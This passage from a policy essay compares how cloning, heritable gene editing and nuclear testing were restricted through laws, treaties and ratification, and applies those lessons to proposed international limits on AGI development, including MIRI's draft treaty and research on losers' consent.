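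The ProLife Alliance, which opposed research cloning, took the government to court over this wording. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane ruled in its favour that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, but this meant anyone could now clone people in Britain without a licence. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, announced that he would do so, according to CORDIS's *UK government acts to close legal loophole on human cloning*.

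Parliament responded with a bill that went through all its stages in the House of Lords on 26 November and in the Commons on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (Department of Health, 2001) made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created "other than by fertilisation". The drafters deliberately left out the word "cloning". They named the one permitted method and banned all others, including any not yet invented. Most American bills instead named the technique to be banned.

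Members of the Lords resented the haste. In Hansard (2001), Baroness Knight complained that they could not amend the bill and that the government had ignored two senior lawyers who warned it about the gap ten months earlier. She also noted that the bill did not stop anyone from implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb. Baroness Walmsley pointed out that the government had not consulted a Lords committee that was about to report on the subject.

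They had reason to complain, but the speed did less harm than it might have. Britain had debated embryo research for almost twenty years. The Commons in December 2000 and the Lords in January 2001 had voted by large majorities to allow it for more purposes. The emergency law banned only the placing of a cloned embryo in a woman, which nearly everyone opposed, and left research cloning to the courts. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and in 2003 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that cloned embryos had been under the authority's control.

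### How Europe got a treaty

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, produced the only binding treaty devoted to human cloning. This treaty, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, and came into force in 2001. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead.

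The negotiators agreed on a ban by leaving out the disputed question of research on cloned embryos. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* assigns that question to a separate protocol on embryo protection, which the organisation has never adopted. Leaving it out was easier because the parent convention already prohibited creating embryos for research, and countries that objected could stay out. Britain had not joined the convention, so it did not sign the cloning protocol, but a health department spokeswoman told The Independent's Jeremy Laurance that British law already reflected its principles. Germany, where many people thought the convention too permissive, also stayed out. By 2017, 23 of the 47 member states had ratified the cloning protocol.

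### One vote at the United Nations

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a similar worldwide treaty. They wanted to ban reproductive cloning first. When talks began in February 2002, the United States demanded a ban on research cloning too, and that November the Assembly's legal committee put the matter off for a year.

By the autumn of 2003 the committee had two draft treaties before it. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted to ban all human cloning. The Washington Times (2003) noted that this ban would have been stricter than American law. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each country choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning.

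The committee voted on neither proposal. On 6 November Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations press release, India's delegate supported the motion and said that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning. In December the Assembly shortened the delay to one year. WWRN's *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year* reports that Britain's deputy ambassador, Adam Thomson, told the Assembly that by insisting on a total ban, the Costa Rican side had "effectively destroyed the possibility of action" on reproductive cloning, which everyone agreed should be banned.

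The voting record complicates this accusation. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists every country's vote. All 14 sponsors of the narrow draft, including Britain, voted to postpone, as did France and Germany. They presumably feared that the total ban would win, although its supporters seem to have doubted that it would. Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* reports that the ban's supporters gave up on forcing a vote in December, apparently because they were short of votes.

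Every country wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but that was not enough to secure a treaty, because they could not vote on that alone. Suppose 45% of countries want a total ban, 45% want a narrow ban that covers only reproductive cloning, and 10% prefer no treaty until there is a consensus. If the first group would rather have no treaty than a narrow one, the narrow treaty loses to no treaty by 55 to 45. The total ban loses by the same margin, because the second group would rather have no treaty than give up research cloning. But if the first group considers a narrow treaty better than nothing, it passes by 90 to 10. The outcome therefore depended on whether supporters of a total ban preferred a narrow treaty to none. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), some of them feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research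 cloning.

That ranking is defensible for someone who believes that research cloning kills people. But Belgium's draft would not have required any country to allow the research, and without a treaty countries remained free to allow both kinds of cloning. The supporters of a total ban gave up a treaty against reproductive cloning because they did not want to appear to endorse research cloning.

In November 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by replacing the proposed treaty with a non-binding declaration based on an Italian text. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls for governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that allow research cloning can argue that it is not incompatible with these, while those that oppose it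 can read the wording as a total ban, as the campaign group C-Fam did in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human*.

UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, tried again in 2008. A working group of its bioethics committee recommended a treaty that year, more dialogue in 2009, and a treaty or moratorium in 2010. In 2011 some committee members wanted to vote on the proposal, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. UNESCO then dropped the subject, and so, in Langlois's account, decided against a treaty by default. In 2015 member states became more favourable to a ban, but nothing practical came of it.

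### Why nobody has cloned a person

In a 2007 report for the United Nations University, *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues urged governments to ban reproductive cloning or prepare to protect clones from discrimination. Brendan Tobin told the news agency IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and might appeal to tens of millions of infertile couples. Governments did neither, and almost twenty years later there is no credible report of a human clone.

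Laws only partly explain why no human clone has appeared. Antinori's interest in Britain suggests that people who want to clone look for places that allow it. But no clone has appeared even in the American states and the many countries that have no specific ban. If laws had been the main obstacle, somebody would probably have cloned a person in one of those places by now.

A better explanation is that cloning usually fails and people object morally to practising it on humans. In 2002 the President's Council reported that more than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals produced no live birth, and that many of the animals born were deformed or disabled. Methods have improved since, but monkeys remain very hard to clone. Companies nevertheless clone dogs and horses for owners who can pay, accepting failed pregnancies and sick newborns that human medicine does not accept. The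 Council argued that there was no ethical way even to find out whether human cloning could become safe, because the experiments would be performed on children. Without this moral objection, somebody could have kept experimenting until the method worked.

Demand for cloning also turned out to be small. Infertile couples mostly want a child of their own rather than a copy of one parent, and many can have one through IVF or donated eggs or sperm. Tobin's forecast assumed that people who wanted children would want to have them by cloning.

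Professional norms helped enforce the moral objection to cloning. Cloning a person would take egg donors, an embryologist, a fertility doctor, a surrogate and a clinic, and any of them could refuse or inform the authorities. A doctor who took part could lose their licence and career. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had asked professional societies to apply this kind of pressure. It is hard to say how much these norms would have deterred cloning if the method had worked well and many patients had wanted it.

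Moral revulsion was the most widespread cause but perhaps the least dependable. It wasn't enough to get a law through Congress or a treaty through the UN, and it can fade. Many people disapproved of IVF in the early 1980s, but few do now.

Most of these restraints are missing for AI. When an AI model fails in training, the developer loses money and tries again, using what it learned to build a better one. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI products. AI engineers need no licence that a professional body could revoke, and their colleagues are more likely to admire a more capable model than to report it. Many people fear AI, but using it does not disgust them as cloning a child would. No government thought it would lose a war or an industry if a rival cloned a human first, as some do with AI. AI is easier to control than cloning in only one respect, which is that the data centres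 that train the largest models are harder to hide than a cloned embryo in a fertility clinic.

### Edited children

Heritable genome editing is a case where the moral objection remained but the technical obstacle shrank. Scientists change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and any resulting child can pass the change on. The Council of Europe convention that the cloning protocol supplements already prohibited this in the 1990s, but only for the countries that joined. From 2012, a tool called CRISPR made editing cheap and fairly precise.

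In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until scientists had resolved the problems of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not specify which society they meant, how to measure a consensus, or who would announce it. In a draft report that June, UNESCO's bioethics committee had proposed that the UN make the fundamental decisions once scientists substantially agreed that a technique was safe, although the UN had just spent years failing to decide about cloning.

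In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins had already been born, and a third child with edited genes was born later. There was no consensus in favor of such editing, and doctors had much safer ways to prevent HIV infection. He had written his own set of ethical principles, which a journal published that week and later retracted. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

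The wording was only partly to blame. He hid his work and might have ignored any rule, and the condemnation shows that the norm still had some force. But the organisers had set a condition without appointing anyone to judge whether it had been met, so each scientist could decide that privately. This was another instance of the unilateralist's curse, since one scientist was enough to break the norm.

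British law had avoided this ambiguity. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a London biologist, applied to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to edit embryos for research. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* explains that the authority could license such work for up to 14 days, but the law prohibited transferring an edited embryo to a woman. Only Parliament could lift that prohibition, so Niakan did not have to judge whether society agreed.

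In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists proposed in *Nature* that countries promise not to allow the creation of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to proceed would give public notice and consult other countries. Its own government would judge whether its citizens had reached a broad consensus, though a government eager to attract clinics might declare one too soon.

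| Restriction | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US cloning bill, 1997 (never passed) | Five years pass without renewal | Congress |
| British ban on transferring cloned or edited embryos | A change in the law | Parliament |
| US block on trials of edited embryos, since 2015 | Congress leaves it out of a yearly spending law | Congress |
| Summit statement, 2015 | Safety and "broad societal consensus" | Nobody named |
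| *Nature* proposal, 2019 | A fixed period, then notice and national consensus | Each government |

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited children. A fixed end date is easier to check than a consensus, but the organisations had no power to enforce the moratorium. Within months, two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, promised to proceed only if its research showed that the method was safe. The company would therefore decide for itself whether it had met the summit's first condition, safety. Nobody has been given the job of deciding whether the second, a consensus in society, has been met.

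## Treaty ratification

The UN never agreed on the text of a cloning treaty. Even when states agree on a text, the treaty does not take effect until the required states ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, has had a final text since 1996 and is still not in force. A treaty to forgo AGI would also need both an agreed text and ratification.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

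| Step | What happens | The test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Diplomats work out a text | More than two years of talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva |
| Adoption | The negotiators, or an international body, fix the final wording | The UN General Assembly did so on 10 September 1996 |
| Signature | A government shows that it intends to join | 188 states since 24 September 1996 |
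| Domestic approval | A parliament, or occasionally the voters, lets the government join | The US Senate refused in 1999 |
| Ratification | The state formally binds itself | 179 states |
| Entry into force | The treaty takes effect once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified | 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies; nine are missing |
| Withdrawal | A state gives notice and leaves | Six months' notice |

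Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a government that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification may also require new domestic laws. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed an act the next year to make American companies comply.

The test ban nearly failed before anyone could sign it, because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and India rejected the draft. According to *History of the Treaty*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, India objected mainly to the rule on entry into force, which it considered unprecedented. The rule required ratification by 44 states, including India, before the treaty could take effect. Other governments took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could no longer block the text,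 but the treaty still cannot enter into force without India, which has never signed it.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with one another. At the second, each takes the agreement home to the people who must approve it. Those people cannot change the text without reopening the talks, so they must choose between this agreement and none. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of all agreements that would win enough support at home. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

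Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a pause in training larger AI models. China's leaders will accept any pause of at least three years, and a majority of the US Senate will accept up to six. If approval takes only a majority, the negotiators can agree on anything from three to six years. But if it takes two thirds of the Senate, they also need the votes of senators who are more reluctant and will accept no more than four. The pause must then last between three and four years, which is closer to what the reluctant senators want. If those senators would accept no more than two years, no pause would be acceptable to both them and China.

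A strict approval rule helps a country's negotiators unless it is so strict that it makes agreement impossible. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

Disagreement within a country can make a treaty easier to negotiate. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of the people who must approve prefer treaty A to no treaty, and no treaty to treaty B. Another 45% have the reverse ranking. The last 10% prefer B but would accept either. Each treaty would beat no treaty by 55 to 45, so the negotiators can agree to whichever one the other country prefers. Under a two-thirds rule, neither treaty would pass. In the similar example about the UN cloning vote, the last 10% preferred no treaty, and both drafts lost.

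Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise on purpose, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise ratified. Other countries may struggle to tell these apart, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament. This would be a serious problem in a race to build AGI. If an American president signed a treaty to pause development and the Senate spent two years debating it, China would have to decide whether to stop in the meantime.

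Ratification in Putnam's sense need not be democratic. It includes the consent of anyone who could block the agreement in practice, such as the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. The leaders of China's Communist Party would be able to block an AI treaty. In the United States, AI companies might have some of that power too, because inspectors would need their cooperation.

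### Thirty-four senators

Bill Clinton signed the test ban treaty on the day it opened for signature and called it the "longest-sought, hardest-fought prize in arms control history". Republican opponents argued that it would make the American arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving it short of a simple majority as well as the 67 votes it needed.

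The Senate has voted down only 22 treaties, but this understates the effect of the two-thirds rule, because presidents seldom submit treaties they expect to fail. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty "immediately and aggressively", but he never asked for a vote.

If every senator is present, 34 can block a treaty, so the senators from 17 states are enough. In the 2020 census, the 17 least populous states, from Wyoming with 577,000 people to Mississippi with just under 3 million, had 24.6 million residents, or 7.4% of the population of the 50 states. The share of the population represented by a blocking vote would almost always be much larger, because the senators from these states, which include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho, rarely vote together.

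The 34 least populous states have only about 32% of the population, but their 68 senators are one more than the number needed to approve a treaty. The Senate's rule therefore lets a small minority block a treaty but doesn't guarantee that the senators who approve one represent most of the public.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by submitting an agreement to both houses of Congress as an ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority in each. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with a five-year agreement to limit nuclear missiles. This option widens the range of agreements the United States could ratify. But a president who chose it for an AGI treaty after counting the votes in the Senate would give opponents a good reason to call the result unfair. Congress and the president should settle which route applies before they know what the treaty contains.

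### A ban that holds without being in force

The 44 states that must ratify the test ban are those that had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated it. The list makes sense on security grounds, since it is risky for a country to give up testing while a capable rival does not. But it gives each of the 44 a veto. By the veto arithmetic described earlier, even if each had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only about 10%. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

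The ninth missing state is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Russia cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Senate's refusal gave Russia a convenient excuse but did not force it to revoke.

Countries have nevertheless almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 tests in the decades before the treaty, and fewer than a dozen since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea, the only country to test this century, tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The organisation that the treaty created already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

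It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. The five largest nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the time it opened for signature. They had plenty of data from earlier explosions and could maintain their weapons without new tests. The countries that tested afterwards were newer nuclear powers with more to learn from testing. The norm was therefore easiest to keep for countries that had little to gain from testing. AI companies are in a different position, because each expects its next training run to produce a better model. Cheating on an AI ban may also be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground far beyond the test site.

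The lack of legal force has had a cost even for the test ban. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a very small test at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections of the site might help settle the dispute, but they can begin only when the treaty is in force, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains. (The association campaigns for the treaty.)

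In October 2025 Donald Trump said that he had ordered the United States to resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries were doing it. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none. But Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off others. An informal ban depends on each country believing that the others are keeping to it, and without inspections an unproven accusation can weaken that belief.

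### What ratification adds to legitimacy

Ratification is a public act by which a state consents to an exact text, so it is clear whether it has happened, whereas people would have to guess whether there was "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in". In a democracy, elected representatives have usually also debated the text and could have rejected it. This is an advantage over a promise between two presidents or a voluntary pledge by companies.

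However, the consent comes from states, and each state normally counts once, regardless of its population or how its government came to power. North Korea's ratification would do as much as India's to bring the test ban into force. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to relying on state consent applies here.

Leaving a treaty is often easier than joining it. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, but it sets out no procedure for ending one. Presidents can apparently withdraw without the Senate's consent. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote.

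Rules that require a parliament's approval to join a treaty but not to leave it are backwards for a treaty against AGI. Later voters could reverse a decision to join, but leaving might lead to AGI being built, which they could not undo. A parliament could protect itself by requiring its own approval for withdrawal. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement when it ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice that Britain was leaving the European Union.

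Citizens seldom vote on treaties, but some countries allow it. In Switzerland, joining a supranational community or an organisation for collective security requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. For several other kinds of treaty, including those of unlimited duration that later governments could not terminate, 50,000 citizens can force a referendum. About three quarters of Swiss voters rejected UN membership in 1986. In 2002 they approved it with 55% of the vote, but by only 12 cantons to 11.

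Ireland holds a referendum when an EU treaty requires a change to its constitution. Voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008, then approved each about sixteen months later, after the government obtained assurances on subjects such as military neutrality. Critics complained that the government kept asking until it got the answer it wanted. The complaint is fair, because the procedure offers a second vote only to a losing government. This is less worrying when voters can later abandon the proposal, and would be most worrying if the proposal were to build AGI.

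A referendum also shifts power between countries. Every EU member had to ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, so when Ireland, with about 1% of the EU's population, voted no, it delayed the treaty for the other 26 members. The referendum gave Irish citizens more control over the decision at the expense of everyone else in the EU. Requiring a referendum in every country before an AI treaty could take effect would create a more severe version of the problem of the 44 states.

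### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened the first international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and the convention was not in force.

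The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries and about 450 million people but counts as one. San Marino, a member with fewer than 40,000 people, has also signed. Its ratification would bring the convention closer to taking effect than the EU's did, because it would count toward both the five ratifications and the three from members.

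The European Parliament had to consent before the EU could ratify the convention, and it did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The margin suggests that the convention is not very controversial, yet it has gone more than two years without the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit how capable a system may become, so its entry into force would neither authorize nor forbid AGI.

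### A treaty run by two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would set such a limit. The draft is an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty's highest body is an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day.

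| Matter | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Entry into force | The closing articles set no rule |
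| Amendment | Takes effect once the Executive Council agrees |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
| Resumption of development | No fixed procedure |

These limits are strict. A training run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train them much further.

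The gap on entry into force matters, as the test ban shows. If the treaty had to wait for every country that could build a dangerous system, any of them could hold it up for decades. If American and Chinese ratification were enough, it could take effect quickly, but with the formal consent of only two states. Even that would be difficult, because the draft would let Chinese inspectors stop a training run on American soil, and it is hard to imagine 67 senators agreeing to this today. The institute concedes that the political will does not exist and suggests smaller first steps, such as confidential information exchanges between the two governments. In Putnam's terms, those steps might enlarge both win-sets by giving each side some experience of checking the other.

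The institute argues that so small a council would be more effective. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so no agreement can work without them, and each added member with a veto would make the rules slower to change. The rules must keep up with the technology. The institute estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If ratification took two years, a limit of 10^24 operations would by then allow what had required 9 × 10^24 when negotiators set the limit. A treaty whose members had to ratify every adjustment would soon be useless. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change needs the Council's approval after 30 days.

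But the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's population. Under the all-affected principle, the other four fifths are entitled to a say, yet the draft lets them only recommend changes, attend review conferences and join the Council's discussions if invited. The parliament of Brazil or India could ratify one text and later find its country bound by another that the United States and China had agreed between themselves.

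The draft treaty would bar countries that did not join from owning large clusters of AI chips. If there were credible evidence that one of them was trying to build superintelligence, members could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to stop it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Lawyers dispute whether that right covers an attack on a threat that does not yet exist. Ratification under these conditions is weak evidence of consent. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to ratify at all, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The institute suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

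In the proposal's main text, the institute answers the charge of authoritarianism by comparing the treaty with having no agreement. It argues that without one, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. Two governments that watch each other are probably better than that, but this doesn't show that the Council must be limited to two governments. Other countries could vote without holding a veto, which would cause less delay than giving them vetoes. Effectiveness also doesn't explain why the technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing but much less to the other members. Some of this information would be secret for good reason, but under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution with this much power owes outsiders enough information to judge it.

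The institute expects the halt to last for decades if necessary. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt include a research field with years of success at making AI systems safe, agreement that the field's methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. They do not include a public vote, although the proposal begins by citing the 2025 statement that asked for "strong public buy-in".

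Under the amendment rule, the American and Chinese governments could also lift the ban for the whole world whenever they both wished, without asking any other country or any voters. Fast decisions by a small council are easiest to defend when they tighten the limits, because a mistake causes delay and the council can correct it. A decision to permit superintelligence might be irreversible, so the need for speed is a much weaker argument for letting a small council make it. The draft could keep its quick procedure for tightening the limits and require the members to ratify any change that loosened the ban.

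## Whether the losing side accepts the result

A referendum binds the losing side as well as the winners, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In Austria's 1978 referendum, the losing side was almost half of the voters. If enough of the losers refuse to obey, the decision fails in practice. Political scientists call the losers' willingness to accept a decision "losers' consent". In *Losers' Consent* (2005), Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues argue that losing leaves people with mixed feelings about the authorities, and that a democracy may not survive if the losers reject their defeat.

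### Measuring consent

One way to measure losers' consent is to ask the winners and losers of an election the same questions, such as whether they trust parliament, and compare the answers. Anderson and colleagues did this for 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist countries, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's page *Losers' Consent*. Another way is to run an experiment that varies the procedure or the result at random, then ask people how fair the decision was and how willing they are to accept it. Both methods rely on what people say, and people who say they will comply may not.

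Even sincere acceptance is evidence only that people see a decision as legitimate. They may accept a wrongful decision because officials misled them or because they see no way to change it. Refusal doesn't make a decision wrongful either, so an AI company that lost a fair vote on AGI would not gain a veto by rejecting the result.

### A party or a donation

The political scientists Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson studied real decisions in Swedish high schools. In their experiments, they gave each class about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The pupils stated their preferences and discussed the choice for about twenty minutes. They then voted, or representatives or experts decided for them, depending on the procedure the researchers had randomly assigned to the class. In a 2012 article, *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the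 Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?*, the researchers concluded that personal involvement did most to make a decision seem legitimate.

The group then compared the effect of the procedure with the effect of getting the result one wanted. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 28 experiments, nine in school classes and the others about imagined decisions. The table shows five of the 28. Effects are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.10 is a tenth of the distance from the lowest possible answer to the highest.

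| People and decision | Procedures compared | Effect of a direct vote on perceived fairness | Effect of a direct vote on acceptance | Effect of getting one's preferred result on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 adults, imagined ban on religious symbols in schools | Referendum or experts | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 202 pupils, real money | Class vote or experts | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 214 pupils, real money | Class vote or experts | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
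| 240 pupils, real money | Class vote or representatives | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 adults, imagined ban on begging | Referendum or local council | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

People thought direct votes were fairer, but using them did little to increase acceptance of the result. The effect on acceptance is statistically distinguishable from zero only in the first and fourth rows.

In the first row, holding a referendum instead of letting experts decide raised perceived fairness by 0.285 but acceptance by only 0.097. A rise in perceived fairness from 0 to 1 went with 0.378 more acceptance, so the referendum's extra fairness added about 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378), and a tiny negative effect unrelated to fairness reduced the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.397, of which 0.323 was direct and 0.074 came from the procedure seeming fairer.

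In 15 of the experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. The simple average of their estimated effects on acceptance was 0.06 for a direct vote and 0.34 for getting the preferred result. Other changes to the procedure had even smaller effects. Letting people speak before experts decided made the process seem fairer but didn't measurably raise acceptance, and electing representatives rather than drawing them by lot made no clear difference to acceptance.

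The one exception was in classes where the researchers sided with the option that had just lost and made the pupils vote again. Pupils whose first vote stood were more accepting of the result than these pupils, by 0.14. This is consistent with criticism of Ireland's repeated EU referendums.

Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a reasonably democratic government has little to gain from improving its procedures. I'd

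 rather have won, any loser might say, but no government can give both sides the result they want. If the public splits 55 to 45, siding with the majority instead of the minority raises average acceptance by only 0.34 × 0.10, or about 0.03. A direct vote raises it by 0.06, and Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign that procedures affected winners and losers differently. On these averages, the procedure matters more than which side wins unless the split is wider than about 59 to 41. The school experiments alone put that point at about 56 to 44.

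Getting the preferred result also mattered about half as much in the classrooms as in the imagined decisions (0.21 against 0.39 on average). People may overestimate how badly they would take a defeat, or defeat by classmates may be easier to accept, especially when only a party is at stake.

### How large a majority persuades the losers

Voters do not regard all referendum wins as equal, although President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey compared his narrow win in a 2017 constitutional referendum to football, where a 1–0 win counts as much as 5–0. In an experiment in Norway, Arnesen (2019) varied the turnout, the size of the majority and the winning side in hypothetical votes on EU membership. The share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from nearly everyone to only a quarter, depending on the combination.

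In the Norwegian experiment, losers were much less likely than winners to want the government to follow the result, whatever the turnout and margin, and they needed a larger majority to accept it. Arnesen suggests that people treat a big majority and a high turnout as evidence of what their community wants. A supermajority rule might therefore help losers accept a change. But it can also make losers of a majority, such as the 55% who voted for a change that needed 60%, and the experiment did not test how they would react.

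People also find an unwanted change harder to accept than an unwanted status quo. Arnesen's *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* found this in surveys of 17,956 people in six European countries, and *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found it again in a study of seven countries. It is unclear which side this bias would help in a decision about AGI. Someone who thinks of the status quo as a world without AGI will find a decision to build it harder to accept, while an engineer already working on AGI will find a ban harder to accept.

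### What outsiders think of an assembly

Most people affected by a citizens' assembly never attend it, so their consent depends on what they hear about it. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Involving an assembly made decision-making seem more legitimate, but mostly when the authorities followed its recommendations, as South Korea's government did at Shin-Kori. It made no difference whether it was politicians or voters in a referendum who overturned them. This is a problem for anyone who wants an assembly to advise and voters to decide, because a referendum is pointless unless voters can reject the assembly's advice.

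The assembly also has to look like the public. *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports that even minor biases in an assembly's membership substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and larger ones could eliminate it. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien report in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (2020) that people who see an assembly's members as like themselves tend to consider the assembly more legitimate. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already like an assembly may identify more readily with its members.

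Whether such procedures succeed depends partly on what they are compared with. Suppose that winners rate a parliament's decision 6 out of 10 for fairness and losers rate it 3, while a procedure that involves citizens gets 7 and 4. Both groups rate the new procedure one point higher, but the gap between them is still three points, so it fails if the aim was to make losers as content as winners. Drawing on twelve experiments, Werner and Marien (2022) argue in *Process vs. Outcome* for comparing each group's ratings under the two procedures, rather than winners with losers. One scenario, described in the appendix, concerned a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in the respondent's municipality. According to a summary by PoliSciData, participation raised perceived fairness in all the studies, even among people who disliked the result.

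This is compatible with the Swedish findings, because a procedure can seem fairer to the losers without making them much more willing to accept the decision.

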